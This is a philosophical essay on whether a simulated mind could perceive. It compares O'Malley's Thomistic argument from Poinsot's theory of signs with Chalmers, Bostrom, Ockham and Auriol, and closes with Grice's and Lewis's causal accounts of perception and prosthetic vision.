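# Whether a Simulated Mind Could Perceive, and What Would Ground the Objects of Its Experience

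## What is meant by a simulated mind and by perceiving

A simulated mind would be a mind that exists because a computer runs a program whose states and changes of state correspond to those of a working brain. Nobody has built one, and philosophers disagree about whether anybody could. Daniel O'Malley, in *A Thomistic Argument against the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that the cognition of purely simulated beings would be unintelligible because nothing would ground the objects of their experience. He adds that there would be no reason for their acts of cognition to follow one another coherently and continuously, as ours do. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, reply that a faithful enough simulation would preserve those roles and therefore the experience. David Chalmers, in the Nautilus interview *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*,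 calls it plausible that a simulated brain would have the same kind of consciousness as the original.

The dispute grew out of an old worry about knowledge. René Descartes imagined a demon powerful enough to deceive him about everything he seemed to see. Later philosophers replaced the demon with a scientist who keeps a brain alive in a vat and feeds it false signals. The simulation hypothesis, which says that we are living in a computer simulation, is the latest version. O'Malley hopes to put the worry to rest by showing that the scenario is metaphysically impossible. He draws on John Poinsot, a seventeenth-century follower of Thomas Aquinas, whose theory of signs makes all knowing depend on a relation to something other than the knower. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, also denies that the hypothesis leads to general scepticism, but he thinks that we cannot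 rule it out and that in a perfect simulation most of our beliefs would be true anyway. The two disagree about whether a computer could simulate a mind, and about what the objects of such a mind's experience would be.

### Experience, perception and ground

Someone who asks whether a simulated mind is possible may be asking whether it would have experience, whether that experience would ever be perception, or whether the objects of that experience would be grounded in anything. An answer to one question need not settle the others. Chalmers addresses them separately in *Reality+* (2022), which, according to his *Précis of Reality+*, has a chapter each on the consciousness of AI systems, the accuracy of perception in virtual reality and the reality of virtual objects.

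An experience is a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as having a toothache or seeming to see a red cup on a table. The definition doesn't require that a cup be there, so philosophers call the second state "an experience as of a red cup". Both a person who sees a red cup and a person who dreams of one have such an experience.

Perceiving takes more than having an experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) describes perception as the awareness of things by sight, hearing, touch, smell and taste, so there must be an object that the perceiver is aware of. Matthew Soteriou's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* distinguishes three cases. A person who really sees a red object and its colour has a veridical perception. If the object is green but looks red, the person has an illusion. If the person has the experience but sees no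 object, it is a hallucination. Philosophers dispute what perception requires beyond an object and an experience that fits it.

Soteriou reports that many philosophers give the same account of the conscious experience in all of these cases. Disjunctivists hold instead that seeing a cup and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience, however alike they seem to the person who has them. If disjunctivists are right, the first two questions are not wholly independent, because we would have to establish whether a simulated person perceives anything before we could say what kind of experience that person has.

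A philosopher can accept that a being has experience but deny that it perceives. Terry Horgan comes close to this position. According to Chalmers's reply to critics, *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Horgan takes a being in a simulation to be systematically nonveridical, meaning that how things seem to it regularly fails to match how they are. Chalmers, quoted in Prospect's *Where simulation ends and reality begins*, finds it "very natural to say we perceive virtual objects inside a virtual reality." They can disagree about this while agreeing that the being has experience. Conversely, a camera that sorts red cups from green ones on a production line responds to real cups, but few people would say it experiences red.

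In the ordinary sense, which is the one that matters for the cup, "perception" means the whole process of becoming aware of an object through the senses. O'Malley uses the word more narrowly. In his Thomistic vocabulary, the first stage of cognition is external sensation, in which a present thing acts on a sense organ without producing a mental image. Perception comes next. It uses imagination and memory to turn what the senses have received into an object of conscious awareness. It always presupposes sensation, so a being that had never sensed anything would have nothing to perceive.

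In this debate, an object is whatever an experience or thought is about, whether or not it exists independently of the mind. Its ground is what it depends on, but "depends" can mean several things. Suppose a simulated person looks at a simulated cup. The cup's existence depends on what a computer is doing. Something causes the experience, perhaps the part of the program that tracks the cup. The person's word "cup" gets its meaning from something else, perhaps a history of dealing with such cups, so explaining why the cup exists would not be enough to explain what the word means.

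O'Malley's complaint that nothing would "ultimately ground" the objects of experience belongs here, as does his complaint about continuity, which concerns the causes of successive acts of cognition. But his conclusion is about cognition itself. He argues that what we call cognition would make no sense without a ground, and that since we evidently have it, we are not purely simulated. Most of the argument's difficulty lies in the step from a missing ground to missing cognition. A functionalist can accept that every object needs some sort of ground and still deny that this counts against a simulated mind.

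### Five ways to see a red cup

In an ordinary case of perceiving, a woman walks into her kitchen and sees a red cup on the table. Light from the cup enters her eye, cells in the retina turn it into nerve signals, and her brain processes them. She has a body and can reach for the cup. All of this happens at a base level, a reality that is not itself simulated. One might remove five things from this case: the eye, the body, the living brain, the real cup and the base level.

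The mildest change replaces only the eye. A blind man wears a camera, and an implant relays its signals by electrically stimulating his nervous system. The case supposes that the implant is good enough to give him an experience as of a red cup, and that the cup stands on a real table in front of the camera. The man has a living body and brain and is not a simulated mind. His case shows what happens when a device replaces just one part of the process that leads from the cup to the experience.

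With the envatted brain a good deal more goes. Chalmers (2005), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, describes a brain floating in a scientist's laboratory, wired to a computer that simulates a world. The simulated world contains a simulated body that goes with the brain. When light in the simulated kitchen reaches that body's eyes, the computer sends the living brain the signals that a real eye would have sent, and when the brain issues a command to reach for the cup, the simulated arm moves. The eye, the body and the real cup have gone. The living brain remains, and so does the laboratory. (Neo, the hero of the film *The Matrix*, still has a body in a pod, but his body plays no part in what he seems to see, and Chalmers treats him as essentially the same case.)

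The emulated brain with a camera is nearly the reverse of this. A computer simulates a human brain in fine detail and receives its visual signals from a camera in a real kitchen. The cup is real, but there is no eye, body or living brain. This is the better case for asking whether experience needs living tissue. The envatted brain is more useful for asking whether perception needs a real cup, since its experience is harder to doubt.

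Philosophers disagree about how detailed the simulation must be. In *Reality+* Chalmers supposes that a computer perfectly simulates every neuron and every glial cell (the cells that support and surround neurons). The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) objects to what Chalmers builds on this idea. He had raised the objection before, and Chalmers replied in his 2024 paper that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect, only humanlike. Chalmers points out that brains are noisy, and that any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later than it did and the resulting behaviour would still have been reasonable and human. By that standard, a faithful simulation only has to follow a course that a human brain might have taken.

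In the simulated kitchen, one program computes the cup, the light, and the woman's eyes, body and brain. Godfrey-Smith (2023) describes people of this sort as "just software". No cable connects the simulation to a living brain, and no camera points out of it. All that remains of the ordinary case is the base level, the unsimulated world where a computer runs the program using real electricity.

In the final case, there is no base level either. The computer that runs the kitchen is part of a simulation, the computer that runs that simulation is part of another, and so on without end. Nothing inside the kitchen has to change. The program can go through the same steps, and the woman can say the same things about the cup. If she saw the cup before but does not see it now, or had experience before but has none now, the difference must be due entirely to the levels beneath her world, and inspecting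 the kitchen would not reveal it.

### What Bostrom's argument assumes

The last three cases all replace the living brain. Whether they contain any experience depends largely on substrate independence, the claim that the same mental states could occur in different materials if the organisation were the same. Functionalism gives one reason to believe this claim. It holds that a state is pain because of its causal role. Injury causes the state, which combines with others such as fear and leads to wincing and efforts to make it stop. A silicon system could therefore be in pain if one of its states could play that role. Non-functionalists can also accept substrate independence if they hold that the right organisation always brings experience with it, even though experience is something more than organisation.

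Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument relies on substrate independence because it counts only simulated people who have experiences like ours. *Two New Doubts about Simulation Arguments* (Summers and Arvan 2021) presents the argument in terms of civilisations that have acquired most of the technology that physical law allows. Let p be the fraction of human civilisations that reach this stage, q the fraction of those that are interested in simulating people like their ancestors, and N the average number of such simulations they run. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then pqN / (pqN + 1). If p and q are both one in a hundred and N is a million, this is about 99 per cent. Since N could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that p is near zero, q is near zero, or nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. In the last case, each of us should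 think it very likely that we are simulated.

Bostrom takes the assumption as given and says he needs only a weak version of it, on which experience would arise if a computer reproduced the structure of the brain's processing finely enough, for instance down to single synapses. Summers and Arvan think even this is open to serious doubt. They argue that if it fails, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a living brain wired to a computer. The implant wearer and the envatted brain would then keep their experience, but the other three of the five cases might have none. Godfrey-Smith also doubts that experience like ours could exist in a variety of non-biological forms. Even Chalmers, who favours functionalism, allows that biological views like Godfrey-Smith's are serious possibilities.

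### Two meanings of "purely simulated"

O'Malley and Chalmers mean different things by pure simulation. O'Malley recognises two versions of the simulation hypothesis. In one, we are "purely simulated beings", by which he means that there is no base, non-simulated level of reality. In the other, we are real human beings at a base level, and technology produces our sensations by artificial stimulation.

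In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from *Reality+* published in Nautilus, Chalmers calls anyone who lives in a simulation a "sim". By his definition, a person lives in a simulation if it supplies their sensory inputs and responds to what they do. He distinguishes two kinds of sim by where the brain is. A biosim is a biological being connected to the simulation from outside, while a pure sim is wholly inside it, brain included. One simulation can hold both, as the Matrix does with Neo, a biosim, and the program Agent Smith, a pure sim. In either case, a computer runs the simulation. *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's popular version of his argument, likewise treats the brain as part of a simulation running on a computer built by an advanced civilisation.

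The five cases fall under the two schemes as follows.

| Case | O'Malley | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| Implant wearer | Not in a simulation | Not in a simulation |
| Envatted brain | Real human being with artificial sensations | Biosim |
| Emulated brain with a camera | No place in the scheme | Not a sim, since its inputs come from a real kitchen |
| Simulated person in a simulated kitchen | No place in the scheme | Pure sim |
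| The same person without a base level | Purely simulated being | Pure sim |

The simulated person in the fourth row, whose computer stands in an unsimulated room, is Chalmers's standard example of a pure sim. She fits neither of O'Malley's versions, because one requires a living body at the base level, which she lacks, and the other requires that there be no base level. It is clearer to use "pure simulation" for any scenario in which a computer simulates the mind along with its surroundings, normally with a base level underneath, and to call O'Malley's stronger scenario "simulation without a base level".

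## The argument that sensing needs a physically present object

Most of O'Malley's case against simulated minds comes from what Poinsot wrote about the senses. Poinsot (1589–1644), a Dominican friar, took the name John of St Thomas because he thought his philosophy wholly faithful to that of Aquinas. His theory of signs belongs to the logic part of his philosophy course, which fills nearly 2,400 pages in modern editions. O'Malley quotes the theory from the *Tractatus de Signis*, an English edition by the philosopher John Deely. Kemple (2025) acknowledges in *The Doctrine of Signs in John Poinsot* that this edition is itself an interpretation. Its core is three consecutive questions in Poinsot's own order, but Deely surrounded them with material from other parts of the course, and critics have complained that this distorts Poinsot's arrangement.

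### From the eye to the concept

Suppose again that a woman walks into her kitchen and sees a red cup. On Poinsot's account, the cup acts on her eye and leaves an impressed form in her power of sight. This form is a likeness of the cup's colour. It directs her sight to the red of the cup, and she doesn't look at the form itself as she would look at a photograph. Colours, sounds, odours, tastes and textures each reach us through only one sense. We can detect shape, size, number, position and movement through more than one sense, but always by way of those first qualities, so the woman couldn't see the cup's shape without seeing its colour.

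Mental images arise only in the internal senses. *Christian Philosophy*, an older Thomist textbook by de Poissy, lists four of these: the common sense, imagination, the estimative faculty and memory. The common sense brings together what arrives through the separate external senses, and the estimative faculty assesses whether a thing is helpful or harmful. De Poissy argues that an animal needs more than the common sense because it has to apprehend things when they are absent as well as when they are present. Together, these powers produce what Thomists call a phantasm, an image in which the perceiver is aware of the object. A phantasm is an expressed form, which the knower makes, rather than an impressed form, which the knower only receives.

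In humans, a "cogitative power" takes the place of the estimative faculty. Haldane (2025), in *Aquinas, Perception, and the Question of Realism*, describes it as comparing and combining what comes through the different senses, so that the intellect has something suitable to work on. According to *Deely, Aquinas, and Poinsot* (2010), this power also helps explain how we perceive an individual as an individual, which a bundle of sensations alone would not allow. The intellect then forms a concept of a cup, which applies to any cup.

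O'Malley accepts that nobody has an external sensation by itself. We can separate it from perception only in thought, and he finds it hard to imagine what a bare sensation would be like. So the experience as of a red cup involves the internal senses even in an ordinary kitchen.

### Signs in the senses

For Poinsot, a sign represents something other than itself to a power of knowing. A stop sign represents to a driver that he should stop. This relation has three terms: the painted board, which is the vehicle of the sign; stopping, which it signifies; and the driver's power of knowing. The board is an instrumental sign, because the driver has to notice it before he can learn anything from it. A concept is a formal sign, because we think about cups by means of the concept of a cup without first having to think about the concept.

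Poinsot holds that the external senses use signs too. His evidence is that sight can tell green from white, which involves grasping one colour as distinct from another, although nobody needs intellect to do it. O'Malley lists the three terms of the sign-relation in sensing:

- the knowing power, which is the sense faculty working through its organ;
- the vehicle, which is the stimulation of the nerves;
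- the thing signified, which is the actual presence to the organ of whatever causes the stimulation.

He insists that stimulation alone is never enough. It may activate a power, but a sign must also make something manifest to that power.

This list is hard to reconcile with O'Malley's claim that the external senses use instrumental signs. By his own definition, we must know an instrumental sign as an object before it leads us to anything else, but nobody who sees a cup is aware of the stimulation of her optic nerve. A passage that O'Malley quotes from Deely avoids the difficulty by making colour the vehicle and shape, size and movement part of what it signifies. The woman sees the red, and she sees the shape of the cup through it. The choice of vehicle matters for simulation because an electrode can easily cause a stimulation, but it is harder to say how it could supply a colour.

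### How a known thing is in the knower

Aquinas held that a thing can receive a form in two ways, as De Haan explains in *Simon and Maritain on the Vocation of Species in Media*. In natural change, a new form displaces its contrary, as heat displaces cold when a fire heats an iron bar. In intentional change, the recipient takes on the form of something else and keeps its own, as when a red cup acts on an eye without turning it red. Aristotle compared this to wax, which takes the shape of a signet ring without taking any of the gold. Aquinas thought that sensing needs intentional change because, if natural change were enough, every body would sense something whenever anything altered it.

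The redness of the cup therefore exists in the woman in a special way, which Thomists call intentional being (*esse intentionale*). It only makes the cup's colour present to her, and does not add a second patch of red in her head. The twentieth-century Thomist Jacques Maritain, whom O'Malley quotes, argued that we cannot make sense of knowledge without something like this. A tree does not exist in the mind as it does in a garden, so if a person knows the tree, and not just a change in herself, it must exist in her in another way.

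O'Malley concludes that, because intentional being is immaterial, technology cannot manipulate it. De Haan's account of the medium, which is whatever lies between a sense and its object, makes that hard to accept. The air between the cup and the eye transmits the form of red without turning red, so it too receives the form in the intentional way, though it is aware of nothing. We also interfere with media all the time. A bell sounds different under water, and a cup looks different when the lighting changes. De Haan even counts our own nervous system as a medium that every act of sensing requires. If the form of red can pass through air and nerves, a Thomist needs a further reason to deny that it can pass through a camera and a wire. De Haan may be right that a physical description of what travels through a medium does not explain how the medium communicates a form, but this applies to air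 as much as to wire.

### The argument in steps

The argument that O'Malley builds from these materials runs roughly as follows.

1. An external sense does not form an image in which it knows its object.
2. Its act must therefore end at the object itself, outside the sense.
3. If the act ended at an image, we could find out whether the image was true only by comparing it with the thing. If we knew the thing only through another image, we would have to compare that one as well, and so on without end.
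4. So whatever a person senses is physically present and acts on a sense organ.
5. In a simulation no such thing acts on the senses.
6. So nobody in a simulation senses anything.
7. All human cognition begins in external sensation.
8. So cognition could not begin in a simulation.

Since we plainly do know things, O'Malley concludes that we are not in a simulation.

Poinsot also gives a shorter argument that the object must be present. An act of sensing has to be of something, and since a sense doesn't make its own object, that object must be outside it. If nothing were there, a person would be sensing without sensing anything, which is a contradiction. Imagination avoids the contradiction because it makes its own image, so we can imagine a cup that broke years ago.

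This argument is about when an act counts as sensing. Knowledge is a parallel case. Nobody can know that it is raining when it isn't, because a false belief is not knowledge, but people can still falsely believe that it is raining. Similarly, a person who senses must sense something, but this leaves open whether she could be in a state that seems to her exactly like sensing when nothing is there.

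The comparison argument is about certainty. Poinsot asks how experience could establish that an image is of some particular thing, and he answers that at some point we must have met the thing without an image. This is a reasonable account of what checking involves. If every act of a mind ended at an image, the mind would have no way to check its images. But the sceptic says that this is our own situation. O'Malley has to assume that we sometimes reach certainty about outside things, which is what the sceptic questions. He agrees that we cannot test sensation itself, because the only test would be another sensation, and he takes this to show that sensation is a first principle of human knowledge. A sceptic could accept that there is no test and draw the opposite conclusion.

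O'Malley suggests treating artificial stimulation like the image in Poinsot's argument, since it presents a copy of a thing in place of the thing. But ordinary seeing also involves stimulation, which O'Malley himself lists as the vehicle by which the woman in the kitchen sees a real cup. If stimulation is an image that needs comparing with its original, she is no better off than the envatted brain. If it isn't, the regress doesn't begin for either of them, and they must differ in what causes the stimulation.

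### Ockham, Auriol and the whirling torch

By the time Poinsot wrote, philosophers had been arguing for over three centuries about whether a person could see something that was not there. The terms of the debate came from John Duns Scotus, who distinguished intuitive cognition, which grasps a thing as present and existing, from abstractive cognition, which does not depend on whether the thing is present. The woman has intuitive cognition of her cup while she looks at it, and abstractive cognition when she thinks about it later on the bus.

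Peter Auriol, a French Franciscan who died in 1322, used illusions to argue that intuitive cognition does not need a present object. When someone whirls a burning torch quickly in the dark, onlookers see a circle of fire, though there is no circle in the torch or in the air. Auriol concluded that the circle has a kind of being that consists in appearing to someone. He also cited the trees on a river bank that seem to move when we pass them in a boat, and the after-images that remain when we look away from something bright. He therefore defined intuitive cognition by how it presents its object (directly, and as present and actual) and allowed that the object itself might be absent. This is very close to what philosophers now mean by an experience as of a red cup.

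William of Ockham argued that God could destroy a star and preserve a person's vision of it. His reasons were that the vision and the star are distinct things in different places, that God can preserve either of two distinct things without the other, and that God can do directly whatever he ordinarily does through created causes. Ockham counted this vision as an intuitive cognition, which he defined as one that enables us to judge correctly whether a thing exists, so he thought the person would judge that the star was gone. God could also make someone believe that an absent star was present, but that belief would not be an intuitive cognition. Ockham also rejected Auriol's apparent being, and explained the torch and the trees as mistaken judgements prompted by things that people really see.

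Ockham and Auriol allowed that sensing could be separated from its object, but Poinsot rejected this, at least for the external senses. If sensing without an object is a contradiction, not even God can bring it about. Poinsot's principles explain fairly well why a whirling torch looks like a circle. The flame really is in one place after another, the eye senses it in each, and the internal senses join these positions together. Poinsot says something similar about refraction, which can make one thing look like several. The person still senses something external but is mistaken about what it is.

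After-images are harder for Poinsot to explain, because the bright object is no longer in front of the eye. A follower of his might say that the person senses a change still under way in the eye. But if a disturbance in the organ can serve as the object, an electrode surely can too. Alternatively, the follower might say that the person senses nothing and only seems to see a patch of colour, but he would then be conceding that there can be visual experience without sensing.

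A disagreement about relations underlies this argument. Kemple reports that Poinsot argued against philosophers who deny that relations exist independently of the mind, and counts Ockham among them. If seeing a cup is a state of the perceiver to which a relation to the cup is merely added, then God, or a sufficiently good computer, might produce that state without the cup. But if seeing the cup consists in being related to it, the seeing cannot occur without the cup, just as nobody can be a sister without a sibling. Disjunctivists today take a similar view of seeing while accepting that people hallucinate.

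### Electrodes and demons

The premise that no physically present thing acts on the senses in a simulation looks false for a brain in a vat, because an electrode is a physical thing that acts on the nerves. The electrode also fits O'Malley's description of what the senses signify, since it is present and causes the stimulation. Poinsot himself says that one thing can take the place of another, so that a person really senses the first but judges it to be the second. On that model, the brain would be sensing an electrode and mistaking it for a cup.

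A Thomist can reply that sight is a power of seeing colour, and that the electrode makes nerves fire without showing the brain any colour. This would explain why the brain isn't seeing, but not why it should lack visual experience. Pressing on a closed eyelid makes a patch of light appear, although a finger gives off no light. Even if that isn't seeing, it is a visual experience. *Could Sensation be a Bodily Act?*, by a philosopher who thinks that the soul is a distinct substance from the body, makes the same point against Thomists who place sensation in the bodily organs. It notes that direct stimulation of the brain can produce visual experience without involving the eye, and that an image on the retina produces none if something blocks the optic nerve.

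O'Malley replies that stimulating the senses one by one could never produce a human experience, because the senses work together and the internal senses and intellect are active at the same time. He calls his opponents' view of sensation atomistic. But a simulation needn't stimulate each sense separately. The envatted brain's computer tracks a whole simulated body, so it can change the signals for touch and sight together. The living brain then processes these signals as any living brain would.

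The five cases differ in what is present to the senses. The implant wearer has a real cup in front of him. He senses it if a camera and a wire can belong to the medium, as air and nerves do. Otherwise, only the electrode is present to his senses. The envatted brain has wires but no cup. Light from a real cup strikes the emulated brain's camera, so an object is present, but a Thomist would say that this brain lacks the power of sight because sensing belongs to a living body with organs. The simulated kitchen has no living organ or ordinary cup, but there is a physical computer, and part of what it does corresponds to the cup. Whether that counts as a present thing depends on what virtual objects are. Only the case with no base level clearly has nothing unsimulated acting on the senses, and O'Malley's main objection there is that nothing would ultimately ground the objects of experience.

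O'Malley also thinks his argument covers an extremely convincing virtual reality headset. But someone wearing a headset is looking at a screen a few centimetres from her eyes. She senses the light it gives off, and may be mistaken about what she sees. Poinsot's account handles this case quite well and gives no reason to think it impossible.

Poinsot discussed deception by demons, which in the tradition he followed are fallen angels who cannot act directly on anyone's intellect or will. They can still deceive people in two ways. A demon can disturb the surroundings, such as the air or the light, so that the victim senses something external and misjudges it. It can also act on the imagination, so that forms stored there pass down to the sense organs and the victim seems to see something that isn't there. O'Malley compares the resulting mistakes to floaters, small flecks in the fluid of the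 eye that can look like a dark figure at the edge of vision. With floaters, the senses respond to something real, but the person misinterprets it.

When a demon works on the imagination, there may be nothing outside that corresponds to what the victim seems to see. Poinsot says the victim neither sees nor senses outwardly, but "fancies that he senses or sees". So he accepts that the delusion occurs and denies only that it is sensing. A scientist who electrically stimulates a brain in a vat might be doing what Poinsot thought demons could do by spiritual means.

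O'Malley says demonic deception of this kind is always local. It affects our judgements about particular things, leaves the external senses working, and happens only as far as God permits. But nothing in the nature of the imagination keeps the deception local. Unlike the brain in the vat, a demon's victim can still look around the room. To rule out the larger deception, O'Malley would have to show that somebody without working external senses could no longer imagine anything. He comes close to saying so when he remarks that anyone who stopped receiving physical impressions through the senses would, in effect, be dead. But the brain in the vat is alive by hypothesis and still receives signals through its nerves.

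O'Malley also weakens the appeal to the senses by conceding that it makes no difference to the external senses whether they are sensing a flesh-and-blood person, an avatar in virtual reality or a hallucination. The senses could not detect that they were in a simulation, because judging what is real is a matter for the intellect. This is in tension with the claim that a hallucination involves no external sensing at all. O'Malley reconciles the two by saying that even an unreal object derives what it has from things that exist independently of the mind. If so, a person needs to have been in contact with such things at some point, but not necessarily now.

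### Whether the argument excludes experience

O'Malley cites the Lyceum Institute's *On Signs and Simulations*, where Kemple had earlier argued that philosophers who worry about simulations confuse sensation with stimulation. He sums up his view in the line "one can simulate an object, but one cannot simulate a sign-relation". A man can hallucinate a tiger on the couch and know that there is no tiger. His brain represents a tiger, but he doesn't sense one, because sensation, on Kemple's definition, is a relation to an external object that makes an impression on the sense organs.

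The argument still allows for simulated experience. Kemple says that someone in virtual reality has a real relation to the objects there, though she may misjudge what kind of relation it is and the objects are not things in their own right. On this view, a convincing simulation would contain real sign-relations to simulated objects. Kemple accepts that the technology for deceptive stimulation is possible and does not deny that our experience could be simulated, but he claims that stimulation would not account for everything in that experience. O'Malley, who relies on the same theory of signs, draws the much stronger conclusion that the simulation hypothesis is metaphysically impossible.

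Haldane's reading of Aquinas helps to explain the gap. Philosophers since Descartes have had a notion of experience as a subjective state, which we can describe without mentioning anything outside the mind. Haldane argues that Aquinas had no such notion. When Aquinas wrote of experience, he generally meant something like observation or encounter, as when we learn from experience that fire burns. Haldane agrees that the concept of perception requires its objects to be external realities, and he adds that we understand misperception only by contrast with perceiving correctly. But he thinks Aquinas was explaining how perception works, not justifying our trust in it. If he is right, the Thomist account was never meant to address whether there could be an experience as of a red cup without a cup, because it did not include the notion of experience as a subjective state. On that account, though,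 such an experience would not be an encounter with a cup.

O'Malley can still claim that all cognition begins in the senses. Kemple gives this claim some empirical content. He says that stimulation only calls up what the brain has somehow retained from earlier experience, and that no experiment suggests we could make a brain believe it was sensing from the very beginning. (He doubts that such an experiment would be ethical.) The claim has little force against the usual story of the envatted brain, in which the brain is taken from an adult. The adult has sensed thousands of cups, so her imagination can draw on those experiences. The claim might also have little force against an emulated brain copied from an adult, if the copy preserved her memories, though a Thomist would deny that copying a brain copies a mind.

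The argument is stronger against a brain that grew in a vat, or a simulated person with no earlier life outside the simulation, because such a being would have no stock of forms received from real things. But it doesn't follow that its cognition could never start. Thomists base their claim that cognition depends on the senses on how human beings come to know things, and human beings have always had present objects to sense. We can't infer from their case what would happen if a developing brain received signals with the same pattern from another source from the start. Studies of people with implants can help answer part of this question, because some of them receive artificial signals through a sense they have never used before.

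When pressed on the senses, both O'Malley and Kemple appeal to the intellect. O'Malley says that a person experiences the world through the intellect as well as the senses, and that the intellect is an immaterial power nobody can manipulate directly. Kemple argues that stimulation might convince someone that their hand is on fire when it isn't, but could not deceive them about what fire is. Kemple's reason is that concepts are general, while flames and stimulations are all particular, and no number of them exhausts what a person understands by the word "fire".

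This gives an envatted human being little protection. She could understand what a cup is and still wrongly believe that one is in front of her. Poinsot's demons cannot act on the intellect either, yet they deceive people. The appeal to the intellect has more force against the simulated person in the simulated kitchen. If understanding requires an immaterial power and a computer cannot produce one, then she understands nothing. But this is a different argument, with premises that a functionalist rejects, and it would hold even if a cup were physically present to her. It also does not show that she cannot experience red, since on the Thomist account other animals sense and perceive without an intellect.

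A Thomist has other reasons to deny her that experience. Aquinas placed sensation between the material and the fully immaterial. In a passage quoted by Haldane, he says that things exist in sensation without their matter but never apart from a bodily organ. A simulated woman has no organ in his sense. The dualist paper reaches a similar conclusion about machines for a different reason. It describes a simple robot from the 1960s that detected obstacles, learned the layout of an office and plugged itself in when its battery ran low. The author would not say that the robot literally saw the furniture, because it had no conscious awareness, and holds that a more complete imitation of the visual system would not by itself change this. The robot had real desks in front of its sensors, so what it lacked was something other than a physically present object.

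At least one Thomist, Joseph Trabbic, thinks a brain in a vat is logically possible. In Thomistica's *Aquinas's brain in a vat?*, he discusses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's version of the story and argues against taking it seriously. By hypothesis, we could never have any evidence for it, and a reasonable person proportions belief to evidence. He compares it to the idea that Shakespeare was really a Norwegian who had become proficient in English, for which no evidence has ever turned up.

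His reply needs no theory of signs, and it lets him keep Aquinas's view that the senses reliably acquaint us with the world. It works against a sceptic who only points out that we might be deceived, but it is less effective against Bostrom, who supports that possibility with a calculation. To resist the calculation, a Thomist has to say which of its assumptions is false, and the obvious candidate is substrate independence.

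## What turns an experience into a perception, with evidence from implants

Many philosophers with no interest in Poinsot's theory of signs agree with him that nobody can see a cup unless there is a cup to see. But a cup in the right place isn't enough. Suppose a woman hallucinates a red cup on her kitchen table and, by coincidence, a red cup is standing exactly where she seems to see one. Her experience is accurate, but she does not see the cup. Philosophers call this a veridical hallucination. An account of perception has to explain what this experience lacks, and the explanation has consequences for brains in vats and simulated people.

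### Causing an experience in the right way

The obvious suggestion is that the cup has nothing to do with her experience. In *The Causal Theory of Perception*, Grice (1961) considers the proposal that a person perceives an object if and only if her sense impression causally depends on some state of affairs involving that object. To show that some such dependence is necessary, he imagines an expert who stimulates a man's cortex so that he seems to see a clock on the shelf. There is a clock on the shelf, but the man's impression stays the same when someone takes it away. Grice thinks we would say that the man had not been seeing the clock, because it played no part in producing his impression. In a more ordinary example, a man seems to see a pillar in a certain place. There is a pillar there, but an unnoticed mirror stands in front of it and reflects a similar pillar from somewhere else. The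 man sees the reflected pillar, since that is the one that affects how things look to him.

Causal dependence can't be enough to make something an object of perception, because a person's visual impression of a cup also depends on the sun and on her own eyes, and she sees neither when she looks at the cup. The philosopher H. H. Price tried to exclude these on the grounds that a change in the sun would alter all of her visual impressions, while a change in the cup would alter only some. Grice replies with a case in which several objects are each lit by a separate torch on a dark night. Changing one torch alters only the impression of the object it lights, so Price's test fails to exclude the torch even when it is hidden from view.

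Grice concludes that the object must contribute to the impression in a particular way, which we can pick out only by example. It is the way a person's hand, when she looks at it in good light, makes it look to her as if a hand is there. Grice deliberately leaves the mechanism out of his definition, since people who know nothing about light waves and retinas still understand what seeing is. The ordinary concept, he suggests, leaves the mechanism for specialists to specify.

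This leaves the implant wearer's case unsettled. The cup affects his brain through the camera and electrodes, but the definition sets no standard for how closely they have to resemble an eye. Grice remarks that if we doubted whether a creature with unusual sense organs could see, we might want a specialist to compare those organs with ours. An eye surgeon could make the same comparison for an implant, but she would first have to know which similarities mattered.

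### Changing the scene

Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, offers a way to decide, starting from the idea that someone sees if the scene before her eyes causes a matching visual experience. An experience matches the scene when its content is correct, and its content is roughly what it would lead almost anyone to believe. So the woman's experience matches if there is a red cup in front of her and the experience would lead almost anyone who had it to believe that there was a red cup in front of them.

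A scene can also cause a matching experience by luck. In one of Lewis's examples, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that, when on, give him an experience of a certain sort of landscape. A light meter on his head turns them on if the scene in front of him is bright enough. One day he happens to face a landscape of just that sort, bright enough to turn them on. The landscape causes an experience that matches it, but the man does not see the landscape.

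Lewis argues that a peculiar causal process can still be a way of seeing, so the peculiarity of the process is not the trouble here. If a few people turned out to have visual systems that worked on different principles from everyone else's, as different as digital processing is from analogue, nobody would conclude that they were blind. He also writes that "the blind will see" when prosthetic eyes are perfected. The device he describes consists of a miniature television camera on the head, a computer, and an array of electrodes in the brain. The computer takes the camera's input and sends signals to the electrodes to produce an experience that matches the scene.

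Lewis admits that an implanted computer seems more convincing than one in a knapsack, which seems more convincing than a stationary computer linked by radio. But he suspects that we prefer some designs only because they are more like a natural eye, which shouldn't matter once we grant that seeing doesn't require the natural process. If someone insists that prosthetic vision isn't strictly seeing, he is willing to treat the disagreement as partly about words.

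What separates the prosthetic eye from the light meter is what would have happened if the scene had been different. Facing a different landscape, the man with the light meter would have had the same experience or none at all. The wearer of a prosthetic eye would have had a different experience to match. To state the requirement exactly, take a large class of possible scenes, including the actual one, and divide it into many groups that do not overlap. Let E(s) be the visual experience that scene s would cause. The person sees if:

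1. for every scene s in the class, E(s) closely matches s; and
2. whenever scenes s and t belong to different groups, E(s) differs from E(t).

Lewis adds condition 2 because seeing is an ability to tell scenes apart. In pitch darkness a person's experience matches any pitch-dark scene, but only because it has so little content. The requirement can be met to different degrees, because the class of scenes can be larger or smaller, divided into more or fewer groups, and matched more or less closely by experience. He expects borderline cases, such as rudimentary prosthetic vision.

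Suppose the red cup that the woman in the kitchen is looking at had been green, or had stood ten centimetres to the left. If her experience would have changed to match, and would also have matched many other changes, she sees the cup. If she would still have seemed to see a red cup in the original place, she is hallucinating, however accurate her experience is. How often the match occurs makes no difference. Lewis imagines a prosthetic eye with a loose wire that only sometimes touches its contact. The wearer sees while the wire is touching, even if that happens only once.

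The dependence also has to run in the right direction. Lewis describes a man who hallucinates at random while a fast computer monitors his brain, predicts his hallucinations a few seconds ahead, and lights a screen in front of him to match. The scene and the experience always agree, but an earlier state of his brain determines both. He doesn't see the screen, because if somebody overrode the computer and showed a different picture, his experience would go on as before.

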